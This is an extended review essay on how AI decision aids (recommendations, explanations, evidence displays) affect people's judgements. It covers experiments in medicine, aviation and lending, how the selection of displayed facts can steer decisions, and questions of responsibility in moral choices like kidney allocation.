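Afterwards, Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided. Unaided participants mentioned an average of 3.1 of the 20 facts, compared with 1.6 among those who could request evidence. Kornowicz suspects that people left some of the thinking to the AI even when it gave no recommendation. But someone who read the evidence might have considered several facts and written only "I looked at the arguments", so these answers are a weak measure of how much people thought.

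Software can also help people decide by giving them a shortlist instead of one answer. Kornowicz cites a 2024 experiment by Jesse Cresswell and colleagues in which showing people the most likely options made them more accurate at classifying images. This supports Miller's suggestion that software should narrow the options. The house price and income experiments didn't test that suggestion.

### How much evidence people require

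Two people can be equally accurate and make opposite mistakes. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, measures separately how well a person distinguishes two kinds of case and how readily they say yes. It uses the hit rate H (how often the person says yes when the answer is yes) and the false alarm rate F (how often they say yes when the answer is no).

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

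evidence threshold: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A high threshold means the person needs a lot of evidence before saying yes.

Suppose three doctors each examine 100 melanomas and 100 ordinary moles.

| Doctor | Melanomas caught | Moles called melanoma | Sensitivity | Threshold |
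|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Slow to say "melanoma" | 69 | 7 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Quick to say "melanoma" | 93 | 31 | 2 | −0.5 |

The slow doctor and the quick doctor are both right 81% of the time, but the slow one misses 31 cancers, while the quick one misses seven and alarms 31 healthy patients.

Benk and Miller used these measures to look for effects that would not show up in accuracy. Their 290 British participants saw sets of 16 words, including misleading ones, and decided whether a given theme was present. One group worked alone. The others had help from stored GPT-4 output that was right 70% of the time. Some saw only a recommendation, some also saw an explanation, and some could also explore other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

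The groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity, but they did differ in their thresholds. Unaided people had a threshold of about 1.16.

| Help | Change in threshold compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and exploration | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (could be chance) |

People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, and explaining the recommendation lowered their threshold further. Letting them explore other interpretations didn't undo the effect. People who knew more about such puzzles were better at telling which themes were present and which weren't, but their threshold was no different.

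The difference between evidence and a bare recommendation is uncertain, because their thresholds were only 0.10 apart and each change in the table has a standard error of 0.06. Benk and Miller compared each kind of help with no help. Even if only one kind differs reliably from no help, the two kinds may not differ reliably from each other. The case against explained recommendations is stronger, because they moved the threshold nearly four times as far as evidence did.

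Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", but it isn't necessarily harmful. A threshold of 1.16 is very cautious. If sensitivity is 1 and half of the puzzles contain the theme, an unaided person at that threshold would find about 25 of every 100 real themes and accept about five of every 100 false ones. With an explained recommendation, they would find 37 and accept nine, a gain of about 12 real themes for four or five extra false alarms.

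The lower threshold is then better unless a false alarm is at least 2.7 times as bad as a miss. Benk and Miller's motivating example is a forensic analyst who matches suspects to digital files. Accusing an innocent person could easily be that bad, in which case the shift would do harm. In melanoma screening, a miss is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so the same shift would help.

An organisation that knows about a stable shift can correct for it, for instance by telling analysts to ask for stronger evidence. But people who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their thresholds further between the ten practice puzzles and the ten test puzzles, while the unaided group and the evidence group didn't. If thresholds keep drifting as people get used to a tool, a hospital that measures them only at the start could miss the problem.

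### Time and effort

Exploring evidence usually takes longer than reading a recommendation. Benk and Miller's participants spent 48.5 seconds on each puzzle with evidence and 28.9 with only a recommendation, a difference of about 33 minutes over 100 cases. In the income experiment, letting people request evidence added about ten seconds to each case, although they didn't report a higher mental workload.

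Le and colleagues found no difference in time between their three groups, which all took about 18 minutes. But all three had evidence to read, including the group given recommendations. The extra time therefore seems to come from reading evidence, and a recommendation with a long explanation saves less time.

The pilots' results showed that a mediating design can also save time. When an engine failed near Geneva, pilots with hints decided 99 seconds sooner on average than pilots with the plain table. Recommendations alone saved 85 seconds, though that difference was not statistically significant, and having both saved 119. In a medical emergency over the sea, pilots with both were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this difference was not significant either. Many had already picked Casablanca as their plan for an urgent problem, so the recommendation only confirmed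 their choice. When Hamburg airport closed and there was no time pressure, pilots took about equally long with each version.

These times exclude what pilots with hints had spent studying the airports beforehand, because timing started only when a pilot opened the system or switched it to emergency mode. That is a fair way to measure an emergency, since pilots have time to spare in normal flight and little once an engine has failed. But a dermatologist who sees a new patient every ten minutes has no such quiet period to prepare.

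### Asking questions instead of giving answers

A chatbot can hold back its recommendation and ask the user questions instead. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research consultancy, tested this idea in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), which analysed answers from 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States to short problems designed to trigger known biases. One group had no AI, and another could choose to consult an assistant that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third had to send the assistant at least one message before answering. A fourth had to do the same, but BIT had told their assistant to ask reflective questions and not to give answers.

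In one problem, a taxi driver has two routes to the airport. An accurate app shows that 15% of drivers arrive late by the motorway and 11% by the industrial route. The driver takes the industrial route, and the passenger either catches the flight or misses it. People then say which route the driver should take next time. The industrial route is still better, but without AI, many more people chose the motorway when the passenger had missed the flight than when the passenger had caught it.

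The table shows the size of three biases in percentage points. For the taxi problem, this is the difference the missed flight made. For the meeting room problem, it is how much more often people kept an inferior room when they had already paid for it in full. For the magazine problem, it is how many people a decoy drew away from the cheap option. The decoy was a print subscription that cost the same as print and online together.

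| Problem | No AI | Assistant that answers | Assistant that asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi route | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Meeting room | 29 | 16 | 24 |
| Magazine decoy | 10 | 30 | 17 |

Direct answers greatly reduced two of the biases and tripled the third. They also reduced anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. In the magazine problem, the assistant could correctly explain that the decoy pushes people towards the expensive bundle, then call the bundle the most logical choice. People followed direct advice whether it was good or bad, much as they did in the house price experiment, but here the advice was mostly good.

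Reflective questions had no reliable effect on any of these biases. Their one clear effect was to make people's answers more consistent across two versions of a moral dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. The dilemma has no agreed answer, so this doesn't show that people's answers became more accurate.

The reflective assistant gave neither evidence nor answers. It could name common decision traps, but its instructions were mostly general prompts, such as asking how the problem would look from another person's point of view. Someone who doesn't notice that 11% is less than 15% needs to be told. Prudence, the friend Miller imagines, would have listed the late arrivals for each route as evidence. The trial is therefore a better test of questions on their own than of evaluative AI.

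Uneven dropout is also a serious weakness in the results. Of the people with no AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who got direct answers and 65% of those who got questions. The people who gave up differed from those who stayed, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, some of the effects could shrink substantially or even reverse. Dropout matters in itself too, because a tool can't improve the decisions of people who stop using it.

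BIT then gave everyone two similar problems without AI. The groups did not differ significantly, so neither answers nor questions seem to have taught people anything they could apply a few minutes later. Gajos and Mamykina had found that people learned from explanations shown without recommendations, but their participants saw reasons about the task itself.

### What happens in hospitals

Clinicians already use the recommendation design. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* notes that the American regulator has approved several tools that predict whether a skin image shows disease, often with an explanation. Clinical studies of mediating designs are smaller and provide more evidence about how doctors use information than about whether their patients do better.

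In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) observed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 doctors to think aloud about four real sepsis cases chosen to be difficult. Intravenous fluids are a standard treatment for the low blood pressure that sepsis causes, but one patient, a woman in her eighties, was likely to need a ventilator if she received them. Each doctor handled one case without AI and three with different AI displays.

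Some displays showed a risk score or a recommended treatment. Others listed unusual features of the case or showed what earlier doctors had done for similar patients. In the most interactive version, the doctor picked a treatment plan and saw how well similar patients had done on it. This works much like evaluative AI, except that the options are treatments instead of diagnoses.

Some information helped the doctors resolve contradictions in the case, and some prompted them to consider alternatives or settle on a plan. They valued information that was new to them and relevant to what they were trying to do at that moment. A tool that is accurate only on easy cases doesn't give experts new information, because they can manage those cases without it.

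The study didn't establish which display led to better treatment. Only five or six doctors used each display on a given case, and nobody knows for certain what the best treatment was. The outcomes of similar patients can also mislead. If doctors mostly give a drug to the sickest people, those who received it will have died more often even if it helped them. A doctor who compares plans on screen could take this as evidence against the drug.

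*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås et al., 2026) describes an 18-month study of a Norwegian project whose software predicts the risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video of a baby's movements. Specialists can usually diagnose the condition confidently only when a child is one to two years old, and earlier treatment helps because a young brain adapts more easily. The developers first tried to explain how the model worked, but this didn't satisfy the clinicians. They succeeded with a simple graph of the prediction, which clinicians could check against their own assessment of the child.

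The software resembles a second opinion that the doctor can examine. It still makes a prediction, so it isn't strictly a mediating design. The team could show each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further care, which protected the children but meant the software couldn't improve those decisions. Only nine infants took part. About one in ten children in such screening has cerebral palsy, so the group probably included at most one case, too few to show whether the clinicians' trust was justified.

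Le's group has planned a more direct clinical comparison. *Domain 2*, a supplement to a newer version of the house price paper, describes a skin cancer study in which each participant makes diagnoses with both a recommendation and evidence, then rates which is better on a scale from −5 to 5. The researchers also interview participants about what went wrong and whether they used evidence of their own from the image.

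This study's material shows how hard it is to produce good evidence from photographs. The software found seven features, which the researchers named. Two are called "irregular pigmentation" and a third is called "dark irregular pigmentation". If these overlap, a doctor could count the same pigment more than once. Another feature is hair, which a doctor should ignore. Experts may spot both problems more easily than the public, which is a good reason to run the study with them.

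### Why the experiments disagree

How often the AI was right explains much of the conflict. Evidence did best in the house price experiment, where the model was wrong half the time. Recommendations did the most harm to pilots in a scenario built around a bad recommendation. In the income and word experiments, the AI was right 75% and 70% of the time, and accuracy didn't differ reliably between the two designs. Both models fall just below the estimated break-even point of 76%, so the designs should perform about equally. That estimate needs no extra assumption for these tasks because, with only two possible answers, anyone who rejects the wrong one must choose the right one. In the BIT trial, where direct answers were mostly right, they beat reflective questions.

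This pattern comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways. A proper test would keep the task and evidence the same and vary only the model's accuracy. It would also need a group without AI support, because a design that leads to better decisions than a bad recommendation may still be worse than no help.

The number of options probably matters too. When people choose among three house prices, evidence on every option includes information that the evidence for one recommendation leaves out. With a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone earns more than the median, evidence against "yes" is already evidence for "no", so people lose the recommendation and gain little new information. Evaluative AI should help more when a doctor is choosing among seven diagnoses, but the house price, income and word experiments had at most three possible answers.

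Researchers also meant different things by evidence. Le and colleagues used weight of evidence. Kornowicz used SHAP credits for the model's prediction and had a language model put them into words. People who saw this evidence were in effect reading an explanation of a recommendation they couldn't see. This could be why the evidence helped so little, since explanations generally add little to advice.

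In the income experiment, people who always saw the evidence scored 0.185, and those who had to click for it scored 0.230. The gap could be due to chance, but it fits the finding that over a third of the second group skipped some of the evidence. Showing all the evidence at once may also bias people. Kornowicz points out that the house price display opened with the evidence for a low price, which may have anchored people to that price.

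Finally, most participants were members of the public doing tasks that didn't matter to them, whereas Miller proposed evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with serious consequences. Of these controlled experiments, only the study of pilots came close to testing such decisions, and its mediating design gave hints about airports instead of evidence for and against each one. Professionals have more knowledge to combine with the evidence and more reason to read it. They also have habits that a new display can disrupt, and less patience for information they already know.

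## Which information should the system show, and how can that choice steer people?

A mediating design gives no verdict, but it has to leave some information out. A patient's record can hold thousands of entries, and a doctor with ten minutes will read only a few. The designer decides which entries to show, and this choice can change the diagnosis even if every entry on the screen is true.

### Choosing one fact out of three

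In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) model software that has every fact about a case but can show a person only some of them. A naive reader takes the displayed facts at face value and assumes the rest of the case is typical. A sophisticated reader knows the selection rule and also considers why the software chose those facts.

Suppose a doctor wants an accurate picture of three facts about a spot but can see only one of them. At her clinic, 10% of spots bleed, 30% have recently changed colour and 50% have an irregular border, independently of one another. Each answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and her error on each fact is the squared difference between her estimate and the answer, as in the Brier score. She makes no error on the fact she sees, and a naive doctor estimates the other two at their usual rates.

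If the software has to show the same fact for every patient, the border is the best choice because it is the most uncertain. The average error is then 0.30, with 0.09 from bleeding and 0.21 from colour.

The software can do better by showing whichever fact most surprises the doctor. When present, bleeding has a surprise of (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and a colour change has 0.49. The border has 0.25 either way. The software therefore shows bleeding if there is any, otherwise a colour change if there is one, and otherwise the border. Guo and Spiess prove that this is the best rule for naive readers when the facts are unrelated and have yes-or-no answers. Here the rule lowers the average error to 0.18.

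A sophisticated doctor learns more from the same display. If she sees only the border, she can infer that the spot isn't bleeding and hasn't changed colour, because the software would have shown her either of those first. Her average error is 0.11.

A designer who could count on sophisticated readers could go further and use the choice of fact as a code:

| The spot | Most surprising fact | Coded rule |
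|---|---|---|
| None of the three signs | Regular border | Regular border |
| Irregular border only | Irregular border | No colour change |
| Colour change only | Colour change | Colour change |
| Colour change and irregular border | Colour change | No bleeding |
| Bleeding, regular border | Bleeding | Bleeding |
| Bleeding, irregular border | Bleeding | Irregular border |

A doctor who knows the code can work out everything except whether a bleeding spot has also changed colour, so her average error is 0.02. A naive doctor's error is 0.32, which is higher than if she always saw the border. The code shows her "no bleeding" when the colour has changed and the border is irregular, and it hides the bleeding when the border is irregular.

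Guo and Spiess prove that this kind of loss has no upper limit and that finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for large problems. They recommend designing for naive readers because sophisticated readers with accurate beliefs do at least as well under the same rule.

### When the software already knows the answer

Guo and Spiess also simulated a naive buyer who pictures a home and estimates its value from a few characteristics. They used survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and scaled the error so that a buyer with no information has an error of 1.

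| Facts shown | Error |
|---|---|
| The same ten for every home | 0.39 |
| Ten chosen for each home | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 |
| As many as reduce the error, typically 25 | 0.13 |

Choosing facts for each home more than halved the error. More surprisingly, the buyer's estimate was more accurate with ten chosen facts than with all 43. Guo and Spiess explain that weakly relevant facts can add noise to the estimate. But the software chose the facts using each home's actual value, as reported by its owner, so it could leave out true facts that would have led the buyer away from that value.

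A real pricing tool wouldn't have the correct price in advance, so to use this method it would have to rely on its own estimate and show the facts most likely to lead the buyer to it. When the estimate was wrong, the facts would still be true, but together they would act as a hidden recommendation for the wrong price.

### What a fact adds to what someone already knows

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure information by how much it could improve a decision:

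value of a signal = best expected result with the signal − best expected result without it

To find what the signal adds for a particular person, they compare the best result possible using both the signal and that person's decisions with the best result possible using the decisions alone.

The paper's example is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Getting wet counts as a loss of 100, and carrying an umbrella on a dry day counts as a loss of 50. If it rains on 40 days out of 100, someone with no other information should always carry one, for an average loss of 30 a day. If it is cloudy on every rainy day and on 20 dry ones, someone who takes an umbrella only when it is cloudy loses 10 a day on average, so looking at the sky is worth 20 a day.

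A barometer that also warns of rain on every rainy day and on 20 dry days is worth 20 by itself. If its false alarms come on the same dry days as the clouds, it adds nothing for someone who looks at the sky. If they come on different days, the two signs together identify rain perfectly, and the barometer adds 10. Amin and colleagues, who modelled this kind of overlap, note that AI benchmarks measure only the value of a model's output by itself.

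Guo and colleagues tested the idea with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so people could make little use of them. One AI used these two facts and the other didn't, but both were about equally accurate.

The AI that used the disguised facts reduced people's errors by 6.9 percentage points when the screen highlighted where it added new information. Without the highlights, it reduced errors by 5.9 points with an ordinary SHAP explanation and by 6.0 points with no explanation. Highlighting therefore helped by only about one point, in an experiment that the researchers had designed to include new information worth highlighting.

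The same method can suggest what to highlight. Guo and colleagues applied it to existing data on people judging whether videos were fake. Information about whether a face flickered could improve people's judgements more than the AI's, so a tool might help people by pointing out the flicker.

### Showing less detail

Designers also choose how precisely to show information. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, had 149 loan specialists decide whether to approve applications from a real lender's records. In some rounds, the specialists saw an AI's estimate of the chance that the applicant would repay on time. In others, they saw only whether the estimate was above a threshold.

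| AI information | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Exact estimate | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

A vaguer signal can help people who give the AI too little weight. Suppose a specialist distrusts an applicant and would reject them if the AI's estimate were 60% but approve them if it were 80%. If the system shows only "above 50%" in both cases, and she treats that like a typical estimate in that range, perhaps 75%, she approves. This corrects her mistake at 60% without changing her decision at 80%.

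But the specialists earned the same bonus for correctly approving a loan as for correctly denying one, so they should have approved whenever repayment was more likely than not. "Above 50%" was therefore equivalent to "approve", and the experiment supports showing a clear recommendation more than it supports showing vague evidence. The specialists also had no useful information that the AI lacked, and following the AI every time would have made them right in 82% of cases.

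*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a different result with people who judged whether statements were true. When people had to make every decision, showing them the AI's exact probability worked best, though a three-level signal, like a traffic light, did about as well.

The method starts by measuring how often people are right at each probability shown. Suppose they are right 60% of the time when the screen shows 50%, 65% when it shows 70% and 80% when it shows 90%. Merging equal numbers of 50% and 90% cases into a single "70%" signal would lower their accuracy from 70% to 65%. The measured accuracy curve bent the same way as in this example, so hiding detail could only lower accuracy.

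People in this experiment did know things the AI didn't, which may explain the difference. An exact probability helps someone combine the AI's evidence with their own, while a simple signal helps someone who would do best to follow the AI. The loan specialists gained nothing from the thresholds of 30% and 70%, so coarsening also has to suit the decision.

### One mistaken belief

Showing an accurate prediction can do harm if the doctor misunderstands the data behind it. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a cancer patient will live two months. Heavy treatment might help this patient if the patients in the model's data received little treatment, but it probably won't if they all received the heaviest treatment.

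They simulated a perfectly rational doctor who uses such predictions to learn how well a treatment works. The doctor chooses between a dose of 10 and a dose of 20, and gives the higher one only if it should add more than five months. In the simulation, survival follows this formula, apart from small random differences:

months = 12 − 0.1 × weight + effect × dose

For a patient with a weight of 80, this comes to 4 + effect × dose. The true effect is one month per unit and past patients received about 12 units, so the model predicts 16 months. The higher dose would add ten months, so the doctor should choose it. In the table's simplified version, the doctor has one mistaken belief, is unsure of the effect, and is certain of everything else.

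| Mistaken belief | Without the prediction | After seeing "16 months" |
|---|---|---|
| Past patients received 30 units | Expects 10 extra months and gives the higher dose | Infers an effect of (16 − 4) ÷ 30 = 0.4, expects 4 extra months and gives the lower dose |
| The effect is only 0.3 | Expects 3 extra months and gives the lower dose | Infers an effect of (16 − 4) ÷ 12 = 1, expects 10 extra months and gives the higher dose |

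The prediction corrects a doctor who is wrong about the treatment's effect, but it misleads one who is wrong about past doses. She would have treated the patient correctly without it, and with it the patient loses ten months. Nyberg and colleagues found the same pattern in the full simulation, where the doctor is unsure of several quantities at once. Making the model more accurate or the doctor more rational wouldn't solve the problem, because she still wouldn't know how past patients were treated.

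These are simulations with a simple formula, artificial data and a single prediction. Real doctors may learn much less about a treatment from one number, which would limit both the harm and the benefit. Still, a tool that displays a prognosis should also display the treatment the prognosis is based on.

### How true information can steer

Leaving out evidence can change a judgement drastically. Suppose 10% of the spots at a clinic are melanomas and a tool finds six independent features in a photograph. Three of them double the odds of melanoma and three halve them, so together they leave the probability at 10%. If the screen has room for only three, showing the ones that support melanoma raises a naive doctor's estimate to 47%, while showing the other three lowers it to 1.4%.

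Even openly withholding information can influence people. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI that withheld its prediction in some cases. The researchers checked that clinicians understood this to mean the AI had no opinion, but the missing predictions still affected their decisions. The design reduced the harm from wrong predictions overall, but clinicians missed more conditions. This increase appeared among those who had not used AI before, who may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

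Software can leave out options as well as evidence. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a system that uses an AI agent's estimate of each action's value to decide which actions a person can choose from. According to the title, this can improve decisions. But if the system removes the best option, the person can't choose it, however well they reason about the others.

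Order and colour can steer people without hiding anything. A doctor in a hurry may stop after the first two items, and pilots struggled to ignore a red mark on a runway they had judged safe. Every list has some order, so a designer can't avoid this influence by refusing to choose one. Sorting the evidence alphabetically, or always by strength regardless of which answer it supports, at least avoids favouring one answer. Colour is harder to make neutral when it is meant to warn people.

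People can also see a recommendation where the designer intended none. Sivaraman and colleagues observed one doctor comparing the risks of doing nothing with those of giving diuretics, which remove excess fluid. The doctor concluded that the AI was "suggesting" diuretics. Clinicians also often chose whichever treatment the display showed was more common.

Evidence can mislead even when nobody has selected it unfairly. In the house price study, everyone followed one-sided evidence to the same wrong answer. Showing more of the same evidence wouldn't have helped. A tool could instead report how often equally strong evidence has pointed to the wrong answer in past cases, which would give people a reason to look for missing information.

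### Less manipulative, or only less visible?

Manipulation usually means influencing people by exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning instead of giving them good reasons. Showing people relevant evidence they can check seems like the opposite, and there is a good case that mediating designs are less manipulative than recommendations. Guo and Spiess point out that software that only selects existing facts can't invent any, whereas a language model's summary might. An explained recommendation also selects evidence but then adds a verdict, so removing the verdict removes one way to influence the decision-maker.

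Access to evidence seems to make people more critical. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people grew suspicious when the AI's explanation didn't match the evidence, even if the explanation supported the AI's verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which reports overlapping results, found that people relied less on the AI's advice when they used the evidence. But people chose whether to use the evidence, so those who did may already have been more careful.

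The case against mediating designs is that they can steer people less visibly than recommendations do. A doctor who sees "benign" knows the software is recommending an answer, and she can disagree with it. A hospital can count how often she follows the recommendations and how often they are wrong. If the software instead shows her three reassuring features and hides three worrying ones, she may reach the same answer and believe it is entirely her own. She has no recommendation to reject, and the record contains only her diagnosis. A company that wanted to sell more biopsies could do so more discreetly by choosing which evidence to show than by recommending biopsies.

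Neither case holds for every mediating design, because the rule for selecting information matters more than whether the system shows a verdict. One useful test is what happens when people learn the rule. If its influence depends on their not knowing it, that is a good sign of manipulation. In the three-fact example, the doctor's error fell from 0.18 to 0.11 when she learned that the software shows the most surprising fact. But if she learned that a tool shows only evidence for melanoma, its list would persuade her much less.

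By this test, the simplified loan signal was not deceptive, because the specialists knew the threshold and how the AI performed, and the signal still helped them. A pricing tool that picks facts to fit its own estimate would fail if it were presented as merely showing "key facts", but could pass if buyers were told how it picks them. It would then be close to an open recommendation with supporting evidence.

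People who know that a rule exists can still draw the wrong conclusions from it. In the simulation with real homes, a sophisticated buyer who saw three chosen facts had an error of 0.26, compared with 0.25 for a naive buyer, because the sophisticated buyer relied on a statistical model of the housing market that was not quite right. A designer therefore can't leave people to guess what an omission means.

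### Making the selection checkable

A designer can disclose or log the following:

| What to disclose or log | What it helps someone find out |
|---|---|
| The selection rule, and whether it uses the system's own predicted answer | Whether the software picks facts for their relevance or for the answer they lead to |
| Every fact the software considered, its weight, and whether it appeared on screen | Whether the displayed evidence favours one answer more than the full evidence does |
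| The order, colours, default settings and thresholds, with the date of each change | Whether people's decisions shifted when the display changed |
| Which past cases the model learned from, and how those people were treated | Whether users are likely to misread its predictions |
| What the user opened, and their answers before and after | Whether errors followed evidence that they never saw |
| Who chose these settings, and who can override them | Who has to answer for a bad selection |

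*Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) proposes a similar description for tutoring software. It covers who has authority over a decision and how defaults, limits and prominence shape that decision.

A hospital can use the log of displayed and hidden facts to find bias that no single user would notice. In the melanoma example, all six features together leave the odds of melanoma unchanged, but the three on screen multiply them by eight. One such case could be an accident of limited space. If the displayed evidence favoured melanoma in thousands of cases where the full evidence didn't, the hospital would know that the rule for choosing what to display was at fault.

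A hospital can also test the display before using it. It could give doctors past cases with known outcomes and randomly vary the order, the colours or the choice of facts. If the doctors' diagnoses changed when only the order changed, the order would be steering them.

To address mistaken beliefs, Nyberg and colleagues suggest asking future users what they think about past treatment and simulating their decisions with and without the tool to find which beliefs lead to worse outcomes. The hospital could then correct those beliefs in training. This audit assumes that people update their beliefs roughly as the simulated doctor does, which researchers would have to check first.

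Users can't do all of this checking themselves. Earlier studies cited in *Show me the evidence* found that only 10–28% of people clicked on an AI system's links to its sources. A busy doctor would probably be little more likely to click a link to "all evidence". It would be safer to put the strongest evidence against the likely answer on the main screen, and to make someone other than the designer responsible for reading the logs.

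## What changes when the decision is a moral one?

Choosing which facts to display is harder when people disagree about which facts should count. Suppose a donor kidney matches two patients. Ana is 34, has waited one year and would probably gain 16 years of life from a transplant. Ben is 61, has waited five years and would gain about eight. A doctor has to choose between them. In practice, national rules usually rank the patients, but whoever writes those rules faces the same choice.

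Suppose software scores two patients from 0 to 1 on years gained and on waiting time, and the better patient on each factor gets a 1. Ana scores 1 on years gained and 0.2 on waiting time, while Ben scores 0.5 and 1. Their totals depend on how much weight each factor gets.

| Weight on years gained | Ana | Ben | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 | Ben |
| 70% | 0.76 | 0.65 | Ana |

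The ranking flips when years gained gets about 62% of the weight. A better model could predict more accurately how many years each patient would gain, but it couldn't show which weight is right.

Reliance on AI advice is hard to measure when the decision is a moral one. A biopsy can show that a doctor was wrong to accept "benign", but no later test shows that choosing one person over another was wrong. Researchers can still check the factual parts, such as whether the software read a person's record correctly, and some answers are plainly wrong, such as choosing by skin colour. In other cases, they can't count how often people followed bad advice.

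Values also determine which facts are relevant. Ben's waiting time matters to a doctor who cares about fairness but not to one who cares only about medical benefit. Software that picks the facts that best predict an outcome can't determine which facts are relevant, because someone first has to decide which outcome matters.

Finally, Ben can reasonably ask the doctor why he didn't get the kidney. "The computer recommended Ana" doesn't answer him.

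### Does responsibility require the software's reasons?

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that people who decide with AI advice often can't be responsible for the decision unless they know the reasons behind the advice. By "responsible" they mean deserving of praise or blame. The argument has four steps.

1. When a high-stakes decision wrongs someone, there should be a person to blame. This gives decision-makers a reason to take care, and it gives the victim someone who can admit the wrong and make amends.
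2. If software decides alone, there may be no such person. The developers may have had no way to foresee the error, or may have built the best system possible. A person should therefore often make the final decision.
3. People are responsible for an action only if they were in a position to know what they were doing. Someone who turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour isn't to blame for the death.
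4. People who don't know why the software recommended something may not know what they are doing when they follow it.

Suppose the software ranks Ben lower partly because past patients from his postcode did badly, and they did badly because their local hospital was poor. A doctor who follows the recommendation knows she is giving the kidney to Ana, but not that she is penalising Ben for where he lives. If the software listed "postcode" among its reasons, she could at least become suspicious.

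Baum and colleagues think reasons matter most when the software's recommendation differs from the person's own view. Suppose the doctor tentatively favours Ben, and the software recommends Ana without giving a reason. It may have detected a heart problem that she missed, or it may be biased. She can't tell which, so either choice would be arbitrary. If the software had also recommended Ben, they argue, its advice would have been pointless.

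That last claim goes too far, because a second opinion based on different evidence can rightly make someone more confident. The point about disagreement is stronger, especially for moral decisions. Baum and colleagues concede that a person could sometimes settle a disagreement by following whichever side has the better track record. Biopsies supply that record for melanoma, but nobody can compile one for choices like the one between Ana and Ben.

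To resolve a disagreement, the doctor needs to know which facts the software used, how much each counted and whether any fact cancelled another. Applied to the kidney, the possible disagreements look like this:

| They disagree about | Example | What the doctor can do |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The software's data list heart disease for Ben | Check his record |
| Whether a fact counts | The software favours youth as such, apart from years gained | Decide whether it should count |
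| How much a fact counts | The software gives waiting time a weight of 30%, and she would give it 50% | Compare the weight with hospital policy |
| Whether one fact cancels another | The software ignores two years in which Ben was too ill for surgery | Decide whether those years should count |

A counterfactual explanation would be less useful here. "Ben would have ranked first if he had not been too ill for two years" doesn't show whether the illness counted against him or only reduced his waiting time, and the doctor might accept one of these reasons but reject the other.

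It is harder to say where such reasons would come from. Baum and colleagues suggest extracting them with methods like LIME, which don't always represent the model accurately. They also admit their example is far simpler than real software, which may use millions of parameters.

A doctor who follows unexplained advice may also be more responsible than they acknowledge. The philosopher Dina Babushkina argues that anyone deciding with AI has a duty to evaluate the reasons for acting on its output. In her example, software reports how likely an animal is to be a dog, and you must decide whether to take it home as a pet. The software has learned to recognise wolves by the snow in the background of their photographs. You don't know this, but you know that you have no idea how it reached its answer. Babushkina holds that people can be to blame for their ignorance if they remain free to look for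 better information and nobody has deceived or forced them.

Baum and colleagues could reply that a doctor has good grounds to trust software that a reputable body has approved. This excuses her for not suspecting a hidden bias. It is a weaker excuse when the software contradicts her judgement about who deserves a kidney, because she then knows that either she or the software is wrong, or that its recommendation reflects different values from hers.

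They also assume that the software gives a recommendation. A mediating design could show each patient's prospects, waiting time and any doubtful entries in the record without ranking the patients. The doctor would then know her own reasons for choosing Ana, and nobody would have to reconstruct the software's reasons. The argument therefore supports giving people access to reasons, which isn't quite the same as explaining recommendations to them.

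However, a mediating design wouldn't remove the postcode problem. If the software used Ben's postcode to predict that he would gain eight years, the bias would be inside a number that looks like a medical fact. The doctor would still need to know how the software produced that number.

### Justifying the choice without explaining the software

Ben could receive a perfect explanation of his ranking and still have a complaint. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a hypothetical organ-allocation rule that is simple enough for anyone to understand. The rule weighs accepted factors properly but also lowers the chances of patients who drive red sports cars, so understanding it would make people trust it less.

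Babic and colleagues base their argument on the distinction between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason counts in favour of the act. In their example, John fears that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the service will test it. His wish to be tested explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

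They think software such as LIME and SHAP is supposed to provide motivating reasons but doesn't, because it only approximates the model. It doesn't provide good normative reasons either, since its calculations don't track what is morally relevant. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and whose decisions someone can justify, even if nobody can explain how it works. Doctors already prescribe paracetamol on this basis, without fully understanding how it relieves pain.

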